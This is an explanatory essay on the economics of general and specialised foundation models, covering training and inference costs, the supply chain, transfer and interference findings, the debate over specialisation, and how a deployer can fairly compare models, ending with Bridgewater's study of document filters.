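# Foundation models as platforms: the economics of general and specialised AI

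## Foundation models and the economic ideas needed to follow the argument

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence model trained on a broad range of data, which its developer or someone else can then adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and others work with images, speech or protein sequences. The term and the definition come from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), a report by more than a hundred contributors at Stanford University.

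Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain that technology companies spend heavily on a foundation model's initial training because they can then adapt it to many tasks for far less money. The organisation that trains a model, its developer, therefore wants it used for as many purposes as possible. An organisation with a use in mind, a deployer, would usually rather adapt an existing model than pay to train one from scratch.

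### How developers make a model and how people use it

A foundation model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, each about the length of a short word.

Pretraining comes first and usually accounts for most of the cost. The developer collects an enormous body of text, hides a piece of it, has the model predict the missing piece, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In most current language models, the missing piece is the next token. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label the data, which can therefore be very broad. By learning to predict the next token across news reports, court judgments and computer programs, the model encodes a good deal of grammar, fact and method in its weights.

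A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers fix this with post-training, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of material: sample answers, people's ratings of competing answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Customers mostly buy the post-trained model as it is, and a foundation model in this form is a general model. A specialised model has been trained, or trained further, to do well in a single task or field. If it starts from a foundation model, that model is its base model.

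Inference means running the finished model to get answers. Sellers charge for it by the token and usually quote a price per million tokens. Input tokens cost less than output tokens because the system processes a whole prompt in one pass but produces its answer token by token, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). Many models also generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens as well. At invented prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a 500-token summary of a 3,000-token contract costs 1.1 cents.

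Deployers can access a model in two ways. Through an application programming interface (API), their software sends a request over the internet and receives an answer, while the developer keeps control of the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their leading models this way. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify under a licence. (Demirer and colleagues, like many writers, call these models "open-source", although the download seldom includes the training data.) Alibaba's Qwen family is a prominent example. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models alone.

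Some developers combine the two routes or switch between them. Alibaba gives away Qwen weights and also charges customers to run the models on its cloud. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced a model called Muse Spark without releasing its weights. OpenAI moved in the other direction, adding open-weight models to a range that had been closed.

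### From one model per task to one base for many

Before foundation models, a company that wanted machine learning usually built a separate model for each job. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, give typical examples, such as models that estimate credit risk, flag fraud or predict which customers will leave. Each model could be highly accurate at its own job but had no use outside it. Building one took people who understood both the statistics and the business, because they had to work out by hand which features of the data mattered.

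*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) was the turning point in language processing. The team pretrained a single model at Google on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, hiding 15% of the tokens and having the model fill them in. They then adapted the model to each task by adding one small output layer and training all the weights a little further on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. Starting from the pretrained model, anyone could reproduce each result in the paper within an hour on a single Google AI processor. BERT set new records on eleven tasks. It also did well where labelled data was scarce. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with only 2,500 training examples, the larger version scored 70.1%, against 61.7% for the best earlier system in the comparison.

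Deployers of BERT still needed a separate fine-tuned model for every task and had to collect thousands of labelled examples for each. GPT-3, which OpenAI researchers presented two years later in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), needed neither. It had 175 billion weights, and the researchers left all of them unchanged while testing it. They put the task into the prompt as a plain instruction, sometimes followed by one worked example or as many as would fit, typically ten to a hundred. On a trivia test, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly from the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score equalled or beat that of every fine-tuned model that also had to answer without looking anything up. GPT-3 did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference.

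Prompting made it easier to try a new task, because it required writing a paragraph rather than assembling a dataset. The 2020 results did not show that prompting beat fine-tuning in general. In *Foundation models are platform models* (2024), Burkhardt and Rieder argue that prompting makes a model programmable, and that this lets outsiders with very different purposes treat it as a platform.

Bommasani and colleagues chose the name "foundation model" the following year, with both BERT and GPT-3 in mind. They rejected "language model" as too narrow and "general-purpose model" because it did not convey that such a model is unfinished. A foundation model, they wrote, is "itself incomplete" and serves as the common basis for many task-specific models. They also warned that a defect in the foundation model passes to everything built on it.

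The word "incomplete" is now only partly accurate. Many customers use post-trained models as delivered, and Demirer and colleagues describe API calls to an existing model as the most common way for businesses to adopt the technology. Yet a business still has to connect the model to its own data and check the output against its own standards. This work is adaptation in the broad sense of anything a deployer does to fit a base model to a use, and it continues even where businesses no longer fine-tune.

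### Four economic ideas

Economies of scale exist when the cost per unit falls as a producer makes more of the same thing. A printed book is the everyday case: the editing and typesetting cost the same for a hundred copies as for a hundred thousand. If a model costs *F* to train and each request costs *c* to serve, the average cost over *N* requests is

*F*/*N* + *c*.

If training costs a hypothetical $100 million, the first term is $1 per request over 100 million requests and a tenth of a cent over 100 billion. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) states that developers must therefore see their models used repeatedly to justify the resources that went into them. The second term does not shrink in this way, because every answer uses chips and electricity.

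Economies of scope exist when one producer can make several things together for less than separate producers would spend, or in symbols when *C*(*A*, *B*) < *C*(*A*) + *C*(*B*). A bakery that makes both bread and cakes needs one oven and one shop, while a bread bakery and a cake bakery need two of each. One pretraining run can likewise serve translation, programming and customer support, which saves money as long as the added breadth adds less cost than the sharing removes.

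A general-purpose technology is one that spreads through much of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further invention in the industries that adopt it. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined the idea this way in 1995, in *General purpose technologies: "Engines of growth"?* The electric motor, for example, is used in refrigerators, drills and lifts. Their central point was that the makers of such a technology and the industries that use it may both invest too little, because neither collects the whole gain from its own effort. A better motor makes it more worthwhile to design a better refrigerator, and better refrigerators enlarge the market for motors.

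*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) applies much the same structure to AI. A generalist and a specialist first agree how to split the revenue from a product. The generalist then builds the technology to some level of performance, and the specialist decides whether to improve it further for one field. In the paper's example, the generalist brings performance to 21 and the specialist raises it to 25. If revenue equals performance and the agreed split is 80 to 20, the generalist receives 20 and the specialist 5, and each pays its own costs out of that. In the model, potential specialists fall into three groups. Some invest in improving the technology, some sell it unchanged, and some stay out because no deal would benefit them enough. The analysis assumes that both sides know each other's costs, which is rarely true when a small firm deals with a large developer.

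A platform is a product on which other companies build their own products. Apple and Google, for example, supply smartphone operating systems, and thousands of other firms write apps for them. A foundation model is also a platform. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, has built a feature on Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic did not have to design that feature or find its users.

The comparison with an operating system is less useful for explaining why platforms grow. Communications of the ACM's *Generative AI as a New Innovation Platform*, an opinion article with figures from 2023, describes how platforms usually grow. Applications attract users, who attract more applications, which economists call a network effect. People choose a phone partly for its apps, but people who use Notion have not chosen Claude and may not know that Notion uses it. They also gain nothing when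 another Claude customer releases a new product. Software for one operating system also has to be rewritten for another, while an instruction in English works, more or less, on any capable model. Cursor, a programming tool, for example, combines models from several developers.

Xu and colleagues point out, however, that a deployer's staff gradually learn how one family of models behaves and where it fails, and that some of this knowledge becomes worthless when the deployer switches to another. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others sent over 90% of their usage to one model.

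A developer doesn't closely resemble a marketplace either. The Niskanen Center's *You Can't Understand Big Tech Without Understanding Network Effects* lists eBay, Uber and Airbnb as businesses that match two groups of people. A company that sells API access doesn't do this matching, and the deployer has to find its own customers.

These differences affect how concentrated the market is likely to become. The *Communications of the ACM* article predicted that network effects would probably leave a few big winners, as in earlier platform markets. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers a single interface to hundreds of models. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because OpenRouter attracts customers who like to switch. If a few companies do come to dominate the supply of models, the cost of training and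 the control of scarce inputs look like stronger causes than any feedback loop between apps and users.

### The chain from chips to users

*Unpacking the AI supply chain*, a brief by Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divides the industry into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. Demirer and colleagues give more detail on the middle of this chain, where one firm may train a model and another may run it.

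| Link | What it supplies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Processors for training and inference | Nvidia, Amazon |
| Cloud provider | Data centres full of those processors, for rent | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud |
| Developer | The trained model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba |
| Inference provider | Answers from a model, by the token | The cloud providers, Together AI, Cerebras |
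| Aggregator | One interface to many models and providers | OpenRouter |
| Deployer | A product that does a particular job | Cursor, Notion |

Training data is a separate input, used by the developer, and the OECD counts energy and networking equipment among the inputs that data centres need. Payments move back up the chain from the user. The user pays the deployer, often by subscription, the deployer pays for tokens, the seller of tokens pays for computing power, and the cloud provider buys chips. Some deployers skip the aggregator, and a deployer with its own machines can run an open-weight model without paying per token.

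Open weights change the middle of the chain by letting any inference provider offer the same model. Demirer and colleagues found more than twenty providers offering some of these models, competing on price, speed and reliability. If only the developer can license a model, the developer decides who may serve it and at what price.

One company can also operate at several links in the supply chain. TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* (2026) describes how Amazon designs its own Trainium and Inferentia chips to reduce its dependence on outside suppliers. Microsoft's strength lies nearer the user, in Windows and Microsoft 365. Google has custom chips, a cloud business, a leading AI developer (DeepMind) and products with billions of users. Firms that look separate may also have close ties. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, supplies much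 of the computing power for training Anthropic's models, and sells access to them.

### Three decisions

A hospital that wants software to draft discharge letters can use a general model or one specialised in medicine, and it can rent access or run downloaded weights. Past results are a poor guide to choosing a model. Hasan and colleagues cite BloombergGPT, a finance model that beat GPT-3 on financial tasks but then lost to GPT-4, a larger general model. Finance is only one field, though, and accuracy is only one consideration. A hospital with millions of letters to write might prefer a small specialised model that is good enough and much cheaper to run.

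The hospital must also decide how to adapt the model it has chosen. Its staff can write better instructions, connect the model to patient records, or fine-tune its weights on old letters. These options differ in upfront cost and in how much of the work the hospital could keep if it later switched to another base model.

Judging the resulting market is a task for competition authorities and legislators more than for any one customer. The OECD finds that foundation models compete with one another, with performance improving, prices falling and the lead changing repeatedly. It also finds that compute, data and skills are concentrated in a few firms, and it expects the risks to competition to grow. These findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the supply chain. A regulator who looked only at competition between models could miss a bottleneck in chips or cloud services.

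## What breadth saves and what it costs

Economies of scope exist when producing *A* and *B* together costs less than producing them separately, or *C*(*A*, *B*) < *C*(*A*) + *C*(*B*). A foundation model can fail this condition for two tasks but meet its equivalent for twenty, because the base model costs far more than any one adaptation.

Suppose that a base model costs 100 to train and 5 to adapt to each task, and that a separate model for one task costs 20. Two tasks then cost 110 on a shared base and only 40 with separate models. Six tasks cost 130 against 120. Seven cost 135 against 140, so the base wins from the seventh task on. If the base costs *F*, each adaptation *a* and each separate model *s*, the shared base is cheaper once the number of tasks exceeds

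*F*/(*s* − *a*).

The answer moves a good deal when adaptation costs more or when one base cannot serve every task.

| Case | Cost of *n* tasks on a shared base | Cheaper than separate models from |
|---|---|---|
| Base 100, adaptation 5 | 100 + 5*n* | the 7th task |
| Adaptation costs 12 | 100 + 12*n* | the 13th task |
| Tasks fall into two groups, each with its own base | 200 + 5*n* | the 14th task |
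| Adaptation costs 20 | 100 + 20*n* | never |

The two-group case might arise if half the tasks involved text and half involved protein sequences. If adapting the base model to each task costs as much as building a separate model, the base model saves nothing.

This arithmetic assumes that both routes produce equally good models, and it leaves out the cost of running them. Breadth can make a model worse and more expensive to run.

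Multilingual models come closest to a measured scope condition, because each language is a separate job that one model can take on. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion weights and fitted an equation to the results:

*L* = *L*₀ + *P* · *K*^φ / *N*^α + *Q* · *K*^ψ / *D*^β

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting text in one language, *K* the number of languages, *N* the number of weights and *D* the amount of training text per language. The other symbols are constants. The estimate for φ was 0.11, so extra languages use up some of the model's capacity. The estimate for ψ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when others are present.

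To serve four times as many languages without doing worse in any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Training compute is proportional to model size times the amount of text, so it rises about 3.84-fold. Four separate models, each covering the original number of languages, would need 4 times the compute. By these figures, sharing one model saves only about 4% of the training compute, and every answer comes from a model that is 40% larger. If the model is heavily used, the extra compute for inference could easily exceed that saving, although the developer has only one system to test and update.

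### How tasks help one another

Any saving of this kind depends on transfer, where training on one task makes a model better at another. Longpre and colleagues measured transfer by training models with 2 billion weights on two languages in equal parts. If such a model needs exactly twice as many tokens as a single-language model to predict a language equally well, the second language has neither helped nor hurt. The researchers measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest.

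English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another. On average, though, languages lost from sharing, even with partners that used the same script. The help was often one-sided, and across all pairs, how much one language helped another did not predict how much it gained in return.

Transfer helps most when a task has little data of its own. Acero (2026), in *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?*, tested this on limit order books, the lists of current offers to buy and sell a share. Acero pretrained a model on simulated markets, trained it further on real Nasdaq messages about Amazon and Microsoft, and tested it on the shares of three other companies. For comparison, a second model trained only on the real messages. With 5% of those messages, the pretrained model's error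 was 0.134 nats per token lower (a nat is a standard unit of prediction error). The advantage fell to 0.096 with 20% of the messages and 0.053 with 80%. The real data covered a single day in 2012, so the shrinking advantage is more informative than the exact figures.

With enough data, the advantage of starting from an existing model can disappear. Longpre and colleagues found that further training of a multilingual model beat training a single-language model from scratch until somewhere between 144 billion and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Beyond that, the model trained from scratch performed better.

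Breadth can also help because some skills build on others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small neural networks to tell whether certain positions in a string of ones and zeros held an odd or an even number of ones. Four easy tasks covered four positions each, and a hard task covered all sixteen. None of 40 networks trained on the hard task alone learned it within 2 billion examples, but 27 of 40 did when the training data also included the easy tasks. A developer who had collected data only for the hard task might have concluded that it was impossible. However, Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad body of text.

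### When tasks compete for room

A model has a limited number of weights, and tasks that share little can compete for them. Researchers call this interference, or negative transfer. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) tests an extreme case by training a model with 35 million weights on facts about 15,000 invented people, enough to strain its memory. A model trained only on biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts when completing a biography. When the training data also presented the same facts as questions and answers, the model answered nearly all the questions correctly but recalled only 18.8% of the facts when completing a biography, because the easier question format had taken up most of its capacity.

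Howe and Wingate also trained models on eight copies of English, each with its own set of token numbers, so that the same text looked like eight unrelated languages. In one comparison, the model needed five times as many training steps to reach a given error. The slowdown disappeared when each word started training with the same values in all eight copies. A model of that size could therefore handle eight copies as well as one, but ordinary training did not produce that result. At least some interference is therefore due to current training methods and may shrink as they improve.

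Apple researchers found a penalty for breadth under more realistic conditions. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) sorted web text into 16 clusters by subject. They first trained one model on text from all the clusters, then trained 16 copies of it further, each on one cluster. A router sent each question to the copy trained on the closest subject. At 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights, the specialists scored 1.5% to 2% better on eight question-answering tests than a single model trained with the same total compute. But 1.3-billion-weight specialists that skipped the shared training did much worse than the single model. The best plan at that size used 340 billion of 720 billion tokens for shared training.

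The comparison favours the specialists in one respect. Only one of the sixteen models handles each question, but the operator has to store all of them, and at 2.7 billion weights each they total about 43 billion. When Seto and colleagues kept just a few of the specialists available, scores fell by about one to three points.

Acero's order-book study found almost no penalty for training one model on several markets. It used three kinds of simulated market: in the first, orders arrive independently; in the second, orders trigger further orders; and in the third, simulated traders react to the book. Acero trained a specialist for each market and one general model on a mixture, all with 14.2 million weights. On each specialist's own market, the general model's error was within 0.0007 to 0.006 nats of the specialist's, against total errors of about 1.3. The specialists did worse on other markets.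 The specialist for the third market had an error of 3.16 on the first, compared with 1.34 for the general model.

Acero concludes that "at this scale there is no cost to training one general model". The scale matters because these markets were easy to learn. A model with only 150,000 weights came within 0.004 nats of the lowest possible error, so one with 14.2 million had ample capacity for all three. The study is good evidence that breadth does little harm when capacity is plentiful, but it didn't test models with too little capacity.

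In a smaller experiment, Seto and colleagues had a model of 12.9 million weights memorise two invented phone books of 80,000 entries each. When the books were identical, training on both together was always best. When they shared half their entries or none, a single model could not memorise both, and if training time was short, accuracy was highest when the first 20% to 40% of training was shared and a separate copy of the model then learned each book.

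### Larger models and models that run in part

The obvious remedy is a larger model. Longpre and colleagues found that the penalty for adding languages shrank as models grew, and that extra weights reduced it more than extra text did. Seto and colleagues estimate that larger models can train on everything for longer before splitting them becomes worthwhile. Changing the order of training seems to help less. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared introducing languages in stages with introducing them all at once, and found that staging neither reduced interference nor improved the final result.

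In a conventional, or dense, model, every weight takes part in processing every token, so a large general model does unnecessary computation on narrow tasks. A question about a late parcel also runs through weights that are useful mainly for organic chemistry. Removing the unneeded parts is difficult. When Michaud and colleagues cut a Llama model of about a billion weights down to a smaller one for Python code, removing parts at random worked about as well, after some retraining, as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that the skill was spread throughout the model. Even so, cutting down the general model and retraining it took less data than training a small Python model from scratch or distilling one from a larger model.

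A mixture-of-experts model avoids part of the running cost. Many of its layers have a set of smaller blocks of weights, called experts, in place of one large block. For each token, a router scores the experts, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion weights but uses about 3 billion per token, so it needs roughly as much computation as a dense model a tenth of its size.

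The mixture-of-experts design saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all 30 billion of the model's weights must stay in memory. This suits an inference provider with thousands of customers, whose combined requests use the whole model, but a hospital running one server for one purpose benefits less.

A mixture-of-experts model has many weights but uses few of them at a time. Its blocks of weights, called experts, need not specialise in subjects such as law or chemistry. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) examined which experts the router uses together across subjects and found a "standing committee", a stable group that the router relies on whatever the subject.

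### One model for every user

Post-training involves a compromise that making the model larger cannot remove. A developer that trains on ratings from all its users tends to settle on the kind of answer most of them like. If most prefer short, confident replies, a pharmacist who wants every drug interaction listed gets a worse default. A clear instruction can often fix that, but the pharmacist has to know to give it.

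Conflicts between skills are better documented. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) started from the Qwen model just described and produced five specialist models for tasks such as solving science problems, reading text in images and operating software. Each was the best of the five in its own field but trailed in the others.

Some developers now train specialist models first and then combine them into one. For its V4 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained specialists in separate fields and then used more than ten of them to teach a single model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twelve specialists. The combined model writes an answer, and the specialist in that field supplies the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token. Training then moves the combined model's probabilities towards the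 specialist's. According to the Solar report, the difficulty is merging the specialists without giving up peak performance in one field to reach it in another.

*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that the loss can be small. It calculated combined weights for specialists that shared a base model, without further training. The combined model came close to each specialist in its own field and was more accurate on average than either. A deployer with only one use for the model would still care more about the remaining gap in that field than about the average.

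### The argument that AI should specialise

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2026) argue that researchers should stop treating general intelligence as their goal. They think human intelligence seems general only because people cannot see what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, yet ordinary computers now play far better.

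They also argue that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more, and that tasks competing for the same weights can reduce performance on one another. Their main example of success through focus is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. They doubt that a system built to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry could match a protein specialist, unless it contained specialised parts of its own. They would judge an AI system by how fast it learns new tasks.

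Goldfeder and colleagues are less opposed to foundation models than their paper's title suggests. They want systems to acquire generic knowledge from unlabelled data before they specialise, which is similar to the arrangement that worked best in Apple's experiments. They disagree that the shared model should also be the finished product, and they object to the industry's heavy reliance on next-token prediction.

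The resource argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that effort spent on one task is lost to all the others. Some of that effort transfers, although the language results show that the overlap can be small. AlphaFold shows that a specialist can lead its field, but its success doesn't show that it would beat a general model with the same data and compute. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite mixture-of-experts models as general systems that succeed through internal specialisation, but the "standing committee" finding is evidence against that reading.

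They suggest combining specialists where a job needs several skills. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, tried a version of this with agents that ran on the same Llama model under different prompts and bid for the right to act. On a set of mathematics problems, the agents solved 57.0% in their best run but only 43.9% on average, while a single agent that could attempt the whole problem solved 51.9%. Dividing up the work therefore did not reliably improve results on that test.

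### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, citing a 1997 paper by David Wolpert and William Macready. In machine learning, the central result is that no method beats any other on average over all possible problems.

Suppose four boxes each hold a black or a white ball, and a learner has looked into the first three. For every set with a black ball in the fourth box, there is another with the same first three balls and a white ball in the fourth, so any guess is right for one set and wrong for the other. If all sets are equally likely, no rule for guessing the fourth ball can do better than chance.

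A learner therefore needs some assumption about which patterns are likely, known as an inductive bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats this as the starting point for any theory of learning, while noting that animals and machines often learn well. The theorems do not show that real tasks are as unrelated as the boxes. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) reports a common objection, that real data are unlikely to be spread evenly over all possibilities. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) makes the related point that many important problems may have structure a network can learn, even though no method can succeed on every problem.

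There is evidence that such structure extends across fields. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that neural networks and naturally occurring data share a bias towards simple patterns, which would explain why one design, the transformer, has replaced separate designs for images, text and tables. In one of its examples, a language model trained only to complete text forecast numerical series about as well as purpose-built models did.

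Specialised models have no advantage under the theorems either. AlphaFold would also do no better than chance if its results were averaged over every imaginable way that proteins might fold. It works because real proteins follow regular patterns. Experiments would have to show whether those patterns overlap with the ones in language or in tasks such as doing laundry.

### The replies from defenders of generality

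After Yann LeCun dismissed general intelligence on a podcast, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing "general" with "universal" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, but he called a system general if its design could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He counted both brains and foundation models as approximately general in this sense. *Response to Blake Richards* defends a more modest usage, in which "general" means "not specific", as in a remark that Boston has nice weather in general.

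Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite. That is true, but Hassabis had already conceded this about finite systems. His own argument is weak because tasks would not compete for room if memory and data were unlimited, so what a design could learn in theory shows little about how much performance a system loses by being broad in practice.

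Defenders of generality can draw a more practical argument from Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Goldfeder and colleagues summarise it as saying that methods that scale with computing power tend to outperform methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. They agree, but distinguish relying on knowledge of a field from concentrating on that field. They argue that the designers of a future protein system may need to know less biology, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

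The distinction is sound, since Sutton's lesson is about how to build a system, not how many jobs it should do. But a system needs data to make use of extra computing power, and a narrow field can run out of it. Broad training is then one of the few ways left to use more compute. GPT-4, a larger and more general model, outperformed the finance model BloombergGPT, which fits this explanation, although the two differed in too many ways to isolate the cause. Chess is different because a program can generate as many games as it needs by playing against itself, so a specialist can use extra compute without learning anything else.

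## Comparing a general model with a specialised one on a given task

A deployer wants to know which available model does its task better, and at what cost. It can usually find out by testing the models carefully on some examples of the task, without having to settle why one kind of model beats another.

### Running a fair comparison

A hospital might want to sort incoming referral letters into urgent, routine and misdirected. Its staff would first set aside several hundred real letters as a test set, including badly scanned and ambiguous ones. They would train the specialised model and improve the general model's prompt using only a separate development set. If near-copies of a letter appear in both sets, a model can score well by having memorised it. It also helps to test on letters that arrived after the training letters, since the model will face newer letters in use.

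Doctors then label the test letters. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores only 90%. Wrong labels can also favour the specialised model. If the same careless labellers produced its training data and the test labels, it will repeat their mistakes and be marked correct, while the general model will be marked wrong for some correct answers.

Errors of this kind are common even in well-known tests. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the items in one of the evaluation sets of BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions in plain English into database queries. Language models are not yet a good substitute for expert checkers. When OpenAI's o3 flagged a mistake in BIRD's training data, it was right 90.6% of the time, but it caught only 24.5% of the mistakes that human experts found.

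Automatic scoring also needs checking. In a pilot by Zhu and colleagues, almost a third of the queries that passed an automatic check were not equivalent to the correct query. One averaged the prices of individual items when the question asked about whole orders, and it passed because every order in that database contained only one item.

Both models should get the same effort and the same tools. A common error is to spend weeks training the specialised model and five minutes writing the general model's prompt. Evaluators should write that prompt with the people who do the work, include clear definitions and perhaps some labelled examples, and improve it on the development set. If the specialised model can look up a patient's record, the general model must be able to as well.

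The hospital should compare the cost of a completed task, because a low price per token is no bargain if the model uses many more tokens or leaves staff with more to correct. If a model costs *m* per letter and sorts a share *a* of them correctly, and each mistake costs *r* to find and put right, the expected cost per letter is

*m* + (1 − *a*) · *r*.

Some mistakes do far more harm than others. Missing an urgent referral is worse than having a doctor read a routine one too soon, so the hospital should count the two kinds of error separately.

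A small test can produce a winner by luck. If two models have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, and each sorts its own *n* letters, the standard error of the difference is

√[(*a*₁(1 − *a*₁) + *a*₂(1 − *a*₂)) / *n*].

If two models score 78% and 85% on 100 letters each, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 percentage points, so the 7-point gap could easily be chance. With 1,000 letters each, the standard error falls to 1.7 points. Testing both models on the same letters and analysing the ones on which they disagree usually makes the comparison more sensitive.

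The result also goes out of date, because developers keep releasing new general models while a specialised model stays the same until someone retrains it. The hospital should therefore keep its test set and rerun it when a new general model appears.

### Best performance and reliable performance

Testing a model only once per question can hide a lot of inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 general models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and with four chances they solved every family. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants.

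Small error rates matter because they compound over a series of answers. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are random, it gets four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time and twenty in a row only 54% of the time. Mistakes that cluster on a recognisable type of case are easier to manage, because staff can take over those cases.

Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so models fail more often on the exam than they would on easy work in general. The exam included no specialised models and gives no reason to think they would be steadier. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a hospital whose letters arrive as scans should test the models on the scans rather than on clean typed copies.

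### Bridgewater's document filters

Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, published a comparison in June 2026 that follows many of these steps. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the fund's researchers trained a model to pick out what its investors would want to read. They worked with Thinking Machines, the startup that sells Tinker, the training service they used.

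The study covered six tasks:

- deciding whether a news article is relevant to a senior investment professional;
- deciding whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates;
- deciding whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question;
- telling reports that are all boilerplate from those with some original analysis, and finding the last page of that analysis;
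- finding where the boilerplate starts in a document;
- finding where the boilerplate starts in an email.

The investors made these decisions easily but found it hard to explain them. For example, they marked an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland as irrelevant and one about his threat of new tariffs on China as relevant.

Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. The investors then wrote fuller instructions and changed some of the questions. They had the models label an article "relevant and interesting", "relevant but uninteresting" or "irrelevant", instead of asking whether it was relevant. A small company's stock market listing, for example, is financial news but matters little to an investor who follows whole economies. These changes raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and automatic methods for improving prompts did not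 raise it further. The best general model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as GPT 5.5, reached 78.2%, below the minimum of 80% the investors wanted before they would trust a system in their daily work.

For the specialised model, Bridgewater first bought labels from outside vendors whose staff were not investors. Models trained on these labels did badly, and the researchers found that many labels were wrong. Having investors check every document would have been expensive, so the researchers trained a model on the vendors' labels, ran it on the same documents, and sent investors only those where its answer differed from the label. If a model can't reproduce a label it was trained on, then either the case is hard or the label is wrong, most probably.

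This method saves a lot of expert time, but it can miss mistakes that the vendors made consistently, because the model learns those mistakes and reproduces them. The researchers used it only to clean the training data and measured final accuracy on a separate test set.

The base model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, scored 44.8% before training. A standard training method raised that to 73.5%, still below the best general model. After several changes to the method, the specialised model reached 84.7%. When the researchers removed four of the changes one at a time, the score fell below 78.2% in three cases. A less experienced team could have made the same comparison and concluded that the general model was better.

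In 100 documents, the best general model makes 21.8 mistakes on average and the specialised model 15.3. The reduction is

(21.8 − 15.3) / 21.8 = 6.5 / 21.8 ≈ 0.298,

or 29.8% fewer mistakes. The same result is a gain of 6.5 percentage points, or a relative gain in accuracy of 8.3%. Against the 50% average for plain prompts, the lead would have looked like almost 35 points, so most of it would have come from poor prompts.

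The specialised model also cost 13.8 times less to run per task. Suppose the general model costs 2 cents per document and each mistake takes $2 of staff time to fix (both figures are invented). The expected cost per document is then 45.6 cents with the general model and 30.7 cents with the specialised one. Of the 14.9 cents saved, 13 come from fewer mistakes and 1.9 from cheaper inference. If mistakes cost less to fix, the price of inference matters more. These figures exclude what Bridgewater spent on labels and training, which a deployer with few documents might never recover.

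Bridgewater published averages over the six tasks and did not give the number of test documents, so the lead may not hold for every task. The researchers also don't say whether the general models' prompts included documents that the investors had labelled. Such examples would have conveyed some of the judgment that the instructions could not. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that both companies have a commercial interest in the result. That interest matters most for work that outsiders can't see, such as how hard the team tried to improve the prompts.

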